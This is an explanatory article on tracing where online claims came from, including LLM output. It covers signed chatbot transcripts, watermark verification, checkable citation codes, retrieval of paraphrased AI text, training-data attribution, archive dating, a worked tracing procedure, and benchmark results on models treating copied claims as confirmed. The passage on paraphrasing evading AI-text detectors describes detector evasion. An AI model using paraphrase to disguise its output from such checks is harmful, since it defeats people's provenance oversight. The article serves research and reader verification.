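The supervision levels also rank texts partly by who wrote them and partly by whether anyone checked them, which are separate questions for tracing. The hoax Wikipedia article on Alan MacMasters, the supposed inventor of the toaster, would have qualified for Level 3, the most trusted, because a person wrote all of it. An LLM-drafted summary of company accounts would get Level 1 even if an accountant had checked it line by line against the original. Separate fields for authorship and checking would avoid this, and the checking field could name the person and what they compared.

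The list of sources has a different limit, which is that it connects documents but not individual sentences. For the claim about inhaling a credit card's worth of plastic, ATML records would have formed an unbroken chain back to the original measurements, even though the number had changed along the way. A program following the chain would have found a human-written primary source and flagged no problem. The publisher also has no sources to list when a model answers from its training.

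### Signed transcripts

A signed transcript would let a user prove what a chatbot wrote. The provider would sign the prompt, the answer, the exact model and the time together. The user could then post the transcript, and anyone could check that nobody had altered it. Unlike a shared link, a signed copy would still work after the provider had removed the page.

The signature has to cover the prompt as well as the answer. Otherwise a user could ask the model to repeat a sentence word for word and receive a signed copy of anything. With the prompt included, readers would see that the user supplied the sentence. A watermark also resists this trick, because a model that is only repeating a sentence has no choice of words in which to leave a pattern.

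Users may not want to publish everything they typed, so a provider could compute a separate hash for each message and sign the list of hashes. The user could then publish only some of the messages, and readers could verify those and know how many are missing. The same method could cover a company's hidden instructions or memories saved from earlier chats. Readers would learn that these existed and might have affected the answer, even if they couldn't read them.

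A signature wouldn't stop a user from running a prompt many times and publishing only the transcript that suited them, and it doesn't show whether the answer is true or where its information came from.

VOW offers part of the same proof without a transcript. Normally, the company that runs the only detector could deny an embarrassing quotation, and nobody could contradict it. With VOW, the provider commits to a watermark key in advance, and outsiders can verify that a detection result matches that key. A positive result supports the claim that the marked model produced the words, but it doesn't include the prompt, and detection works only on text that is still largely intact. The EU's code contains a more modest safeguard. PLMJ reports that the code lets people export a detection result with a signature, a hash and a timestamp, so they can later show what the result was. The exported result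 covers only the words, not the user's prompt.

### Citations that a model can't invent

The records described so far depend mainly on the company behind the model or the publisher of the page. The maker of a search tool can record sources without waiting for either. In the design described earlier, for example, the model cites a passage by its code and an ordinary program turns the code into a reference.

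Tay illustrates it with the question of which public branch library in Singapore is the oldest. According to one passage the software retrieves, the first public branch library was in Queenstown. The model writes that the oldest is in Queenstown and adds that passage's code. If the model had written a code that matched none of the retrieved passages, the program could have deleted the citation.

An invented code almost never passes the check. If codes consist of eight random letters and digits, there are about 2.8 trillion possibilities, so when the software has retrieved ten passages, a made-up code has about a 1 in 280 billion chance of matching one of them. A 2023 thesis that Tay cites found that even early academic tools such as Elicit, SciSpace and Scopus AI didn't make up references.

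But the program only checks that each code is on the list. If the model had left out the words "public branch" and written that Queenstown has the oldest library in Singapore, the program would still have accepted the code, and the reader would see a real reference beside a claim that the source doesn't make. Developers can have another model compare each sentence with its passage, but Tay warns that no method for this is foolproof.

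The references are also only as good as the database. If an entry has the wrong year, so will the citation. The preprints about the invented disease bixonimania really existed, so a tool whose database included them could have cited them accurately. The same is true of retracted articles and published fake studies, which may themselves cite works that don't exist.

The design is hard to use on the open web, where a search tool can confirm that it fetched a page but not that an article named on the page exists.

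A full reference is ordinary text, so it remains readable wherever someone pastes it, but a bare code means nothing outside the tool. The tool's maker could also save the source passages with each answer, so that readers could see what the model had been given even after a source had changed. The record survives publication only if the person who posts the answer includes the references or a link to the saved copy.

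## How can a claim be traced when no record is left?

Most web pages carry no signed record of their origin, and someone who pastes a chatbot's answer usually leaves out its links. A reader can still often find the oldest public copy of a claim by using the text, any works it names, and older copies of the page, though that copy isn't always the claim's origin.

### Matching text against other documents

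A memo published by the Federation of American Scientists proposes "fuzzy provenance", which would show readers where else on the internet a passage appears word for word. A reader would highlight the passage and see the matches within one click. In one example, someone looks up the claim that ginger is 10,000 times more effective than chemotherapy and finds it on fact-checking sites and in social media posts. Search engines can already find such matches, and whoever wrote the text doesn't need to cooperate.

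The memo's optional second step is for AI companies to let search engines index the answers of their free chatbots. A matching search result could then lead to a dated record of the chat. The companies would remove personal information and publish only the answers, not the prompts. The memo concedes that people might still identify a user by reading several answers together. Letting users opt out would protect them but leave gaps in the record.

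Exact matching fails once someone rewords the text. Krishna, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense*, proposed that a chatbot's provider save every answer and search the collection for similar ones. Software turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then compares the vector *v* of the text in question with the vector *vᵢ* of every saved answer:

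score = the largest value of (v · vᵢ) / (|v| × |vᵢ|)

An identical text scores 1, and the provider reports a match if the score is above a chosen threshold. The team got better results with BM25, an older search formula that scores documents by the words they share with the query and gives rare words more weight.

They tested BM25 on collections of up to 15 million saved outputs, with a threshold that wrongly matched 1% of human texts. It found 97.3% of reworded outputs in a collection based on books and 80.4% in one based on Wikipedia. With only a million saved outputs, the Wikipedia figure was 90.0%. A larger collection contains more texts that resemble a given human text by chance, so the provider has to raise the threshold and misses more reworded outputs. ChatGPT's users have billions of conversations a year by the memo's estimate, so a real collection would be far larger than the ones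 tested. The search also found fewer than a quarter of reworded 20-word passages, though results improved with length up to about 50 words.

A match shows that the model once wrote something similar, but not that the claim began there, because a person may have pasted in their own article and asked for a light edit. The method also can't cover open models that people run on their own computers. Even a service that answers only "match" or "no match" can reveal private information. An employer could submit guesses at a letter about a named employee's illness, and a match would suggest that somebody had discussed the illness with the chatbot.

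### Matching text against training data

If a model answered from its training data, a researcher might look for the claim there. *A Human-Centric Framework for Data Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) separates three easily confused questions: whether an output resembles a document, whether the document influenced the model, and whether the developers used the document.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches a model's training data for text resembling its answers. It works with the OLMo models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes all of their training data, about 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens. For each position in an answer, the tool finds the longest run of tokens that also appears word for word in the data. This takes seconds because an index lists every position in the data, sorted by the text that follows it,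 so the tool can look up a phrase like a word in a dictionary. It keeps the runs that are long and contain unusual words, and shows up to ten matching documents for each.

When a model wrote that the Space Needle in Seattle "was built for the 1962 World Fair", a text-matching tool found documents containing the same words. Users of the tool can often open the original web page. Its developers warn against treating these documents as the cause of the answer or as citations for it. The model may have learned the fact from versions worded too differently for the tool to match.

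Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, tested whether the passages that state a fact are the ones that affect a model most. They gave a model trained on 365 million passages one more training step on a single passage and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose. They did this with the ten best passages for each fact, chosen in two ways.

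BM25 found at least one passage stating the fact for 84.5% of facts, but its passages raised the probability by only 0.83% on average. The team's own method, which estimates a passage's influence from the changes it would make to the model's weights, found such a passage for only 51.5% of facts, but its passages raised the probability by 2.11%.

Some of the influential passages had little to do with the fact. When the model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, the most influential passage was about a professor in California whose first name is Alemayehu. The model had probably guessed the city from the name. An obituary of Shumye found in the training data would have looked like the source of the answer, though the model may have learned nothing from it.

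A surer test is to train a second model without the documents in question and see whether it still knows the fact. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) did this with small models to check methods that estimate the influence of training documents. The documents these methods picked out were relevant on average but didn't always contain the fact. Retraining a commercial chatbot for each doubtful claim would cost far too much, and outsiders can't search the full training data of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini because their developers don't publish it.

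### Dating the copies

An archived copy proves that a page existed by a certain day. If the Wayback Machine saved a claim before ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022, the claim can't have come from ChatGPT, although a person or an earlier model such as GPT-3 could still have made it up. The reader has to find the claim in the old copy itself, because the owner may have rewritten the page since. The date printed on a page is weaker evidence, because the owner can change it. A late first capture doesn't prove that a page is new, because the archive may not have visited it earlier.

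Dates can show which page copied which. *LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) collected ten cases in which an unsourced statement on Wikipedia spread to other publications. In each, the edit history and archived copies showed that every page repeating the claim was newer than the Wikipedia edit. In six cases, the Wikipedia article later cited pages that had repeated the claim. One of the original edits carried a "citation needed" tag, which was missing from the pages that copied the claim.

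This evidence is becoming harder to find. Techdirt's *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing It Is* (2026) describes how *The Guardian*, *The New York Times* and Reddit have limited the Wayback Machine's access to their pages, largely because they fear that AI companies will take text from it. Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026) reports that hundreds of local newspapers and broadcasters had followed by June. These limits also make it harder for publishers to prove that they reported something first.

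### A procedure, worked through one claim

The following steps need only a web browser:

1. Write down the claim exactly, with its number, unit, place and date. Search for the most distinctive detail in several wordings, because copies may not share a sentence.
2. Find the earliest copy with a date that somebody other than the page's owner recorded.
3. Look for errors that several pages share. Independent writers can agree because they are all right, but they seldom make the same mistake. There are 36 ways to get one digit of a four-digit page number wrong, so two people who each slip once will match about one time in 36. According to *sciwrite-lint* (2026), the 2003 study which estimated that few scientists read the papers they cite used repeated misprints in this way.
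4. Check that each cited work exists, either in Crossref, where scholarly publishers register their works, or in the publisher's own listing. The title and authors there should match the reference. A missing entry is strong evidence against a recent journal article but weak evidence against an old pamphlet.
5. Read the passage that is supposed to support the claim. *sciwrite-lint* also cites a review of 15 studies in which 14.5% of quotations and citations misreported their source, mostly in serious ways.
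6. Stop at a primary source, or record that you found none and name the oldest copy.

An ordinary title search can't replace the fourth step. Google Scholar can list a work just because other papers cite it, and Tay adds that some library systems turn such a reference into a catalogue record that readers can try to order. In *When Citations Lead Nowhere*, Han, Manoharan and colleagues found at least one reference they couldn't verify in 69 of more than 3,200 peer-reviewed papers.

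Here is an invented example. In 2026, a company that sells loudspeakers writes on its website that playing birdsong in care homes cuts falls by 31%, and cites "Hartley and Moss (2018)". A reader searches for "birdsong", "falls" and "31%" and finds five other pages that make the same claim in different words.

One page is dated March 2021, but the Wayback Machine first saved it in August 2024, so nothing confirms the earlier date. The oldest reliably dated copy is a care charity's newsletter, which the archive saved in May 2022. Its writer reports that one home tried birdsong for 12 weeks. The writer names no study but links to the home's own report.

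The other four pages and the company's page all describe a trial of 12 *months* and cite Hartley and Moss. They probably derive from a version, later than the newsletter, in which somebody changed weeks to months and added the reference. Crossref lists no such article, and the journal's table of contents shows a different article on the cited pages. The reader can reasonably conclude that the cited study doesn't exist.

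The newsletter's link no longer works, but the archive has a copy of the home's report. Staff counted 16 falls in the 12 weeks before the trial and 11 during it, a drop of 31%. The report is the primary source, and it supports much less than the company claims. If each of the 27 falls had been equally likely to happen in either period, there would have been about a 22% chance of 11 or fewer during the trial. The home also had no comparison group.

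If the archive hadn't saved the report, the reader would have had to stop at the newsletter and note that the oldest copy found was from May 2022 and that no primary source was found. That would be useful because it would show that the five pages citing Hartley and Moss added no evidence.

### How well do AI tools trace claims?

AI research tools often fail at the fifth step, checking that a page supports the sentence citing it. *DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Mao and colleagues, 2025) tested AI search engines and research agents and found that 40% to 80% of their citations were accurate, depending on the system.

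LaunderBench tests whether a model notices that several pages depend on a single source. Jiao and colleagues wrote 100 sets of five pages about invented people, places and things, so that no model could already know the answers. In each set, all five pages led back to one weak origin, such as an anonymous guess on a forum, and every page listed which of the others it cited. The team asked 12 models about the claim and how well established it was. Seven models presented the claim as established fact in 29% to 96% of the sets, and the other five did so in 0% to 5%.

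The team then removed the clues in the wording by writing every page in the same neutral style. They changed only two citation links, so that the pages led back to either one origin or two independent ones. For seven of the models, the table shows how many of 100 claims each presented as established.

| Model | One origin, visibly weak | One origin, neutral wording | Two independent origins, neutral wording |
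|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 96 | 99 | 99 |
| GPT-4.1 | 62 | 89 | 100 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29 | 98 | 98 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 | 68 | 75 |
| o3 | 5 | 12 | 71 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 | 4 | 93 |

Claude Haiku did well when the original source's text showed that the source was weak, but hardly reacted when only the links showed that the pages had a common source. Of the 12 models, only GPT-5.5, o3 and Claude Opus clearly used the links, as did a preview of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was tested separately. The team collected the answers in June and July 2026, so newer models may do better.

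Some models can recognise weak sourcing but don't take it into account in their answers. When asked directly about the sources, GPT-4o labelled 97 of the 100 weak sets of sources correctly. When it summarised the pages and then answered from the summary alone, it presented 76 of the 100 claims as established. Adding its own label to the summary cut that number to three. A reader using a chatbot should therefore ask both whether a claim is true and how many independent origins the pages have.

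On a similar task, four human annotators checked 40 of the sets, and the majority identified the right origin every time. They had an easier job than the models, because the team asked them specifically to find the origin, and one of them had designed the study.

In both tests, the pages listed their citations. On the web, a reader or a tool first has to work out which page copied which, often after somebody has removed the links, and LaunderBench doesn't test this step.

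### When every page is a copy

A tool that finds only copies of a claim has little evidence that the claim is doubtful. In a small trial, Jiao and colleagues gave models the pages that confidently repeated a claim but withheld the original page, the only one that expressed doubt. GPT-4o mini presented the claim as established in 23 of 30 cases and Claude Haiku in 5. When the original page was included, the figures were 2 and 0.

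The team also ran an open-source research agent that plans its own searches. The copies it found listed the origin in their references, but the agent never opened it in 120 runs, even when it could have. The agent presented every claim as established when it used GPT-4o mini, but did so in only 4 of the 60 runs with Claude Haiku, which usually detected the dependence from the references alone. An agent that followed each reference back would have avoided the problem, as would a person following the procedure above.

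The same thing happens with real hoaxes and errors. Jiao and colleagues gave two models pages that repeated 20 documented false or doubtful claims, including the story that Alan MacMasters invented the toaster. GPT-4o mini presented 12 of the claims as established, and Claude Opus presented one. When they also supplied a page exposing the error, GPT-4o mini presented one as established and Opus none. But Opus recognised at least three of the claims from its training, an advantage no model would have with a new claim that nobody has exposed yet.

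For ten of the claims, the researchers instead added the unsourced Wikipedia edit where each began. GPT-4o mini still presented seven of the ten claims as established, the same number as before, and treated the original edit as one more supporting page.

Rewording can make copies more convincing. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (2026) tested whether models used as judges would accept news claims. A Gemini Pro model accepted every claim when it saw three differently worded reports, but only 76% when it saw three identical copies. The smaller Llama 3.2 did the opposite, accepting 34% of claims with varied reports and 71% with identical copies. Neither pattern is a sound way to judge whether reports are independent. When the claims were about invented people, the judges accepted true and false claims at nearly the same rate.

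Medical researchers have long dealt with the same problem, since one clinical trial can produce several papers. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) notes that reviewers following the Cochrane Handbook, a standard guide to reviewing medical evidence, should link such papers and treat them as one study. The paper also reports that LLMs give too much credit to papers from the same trial. A reader tracing a claim can likewise count pages that share an origin as one source.

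### Where the trail ends

Suppose somebody asks a chatbot in a private chat how much birdsong reduces falls. The chatbot makes up a figure, and the user posts it without mentioning the chatbot. No search or archive will turn up a public copy older than the post. At most, the user and the provider have copies of the chat, and either may have deleted theirs. If the user ran an open model on their own computer, no provider ever had a copy. Nobody looking at the post alone can tell whether the chatbot or the user invented the figure. If two people get the same wrong figure from the same model and post it, there is no page that both of them copied.

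When a claim's source can't be found, readers can still check the claim against independent evidence. The curators who credited Frank Shailor with the toaster relied on his patent, and didn't need to know how the MacMasters story began. If nobody can find the source of the birdsong figure, other care homes can still test it by playing birdsong and counting falls.
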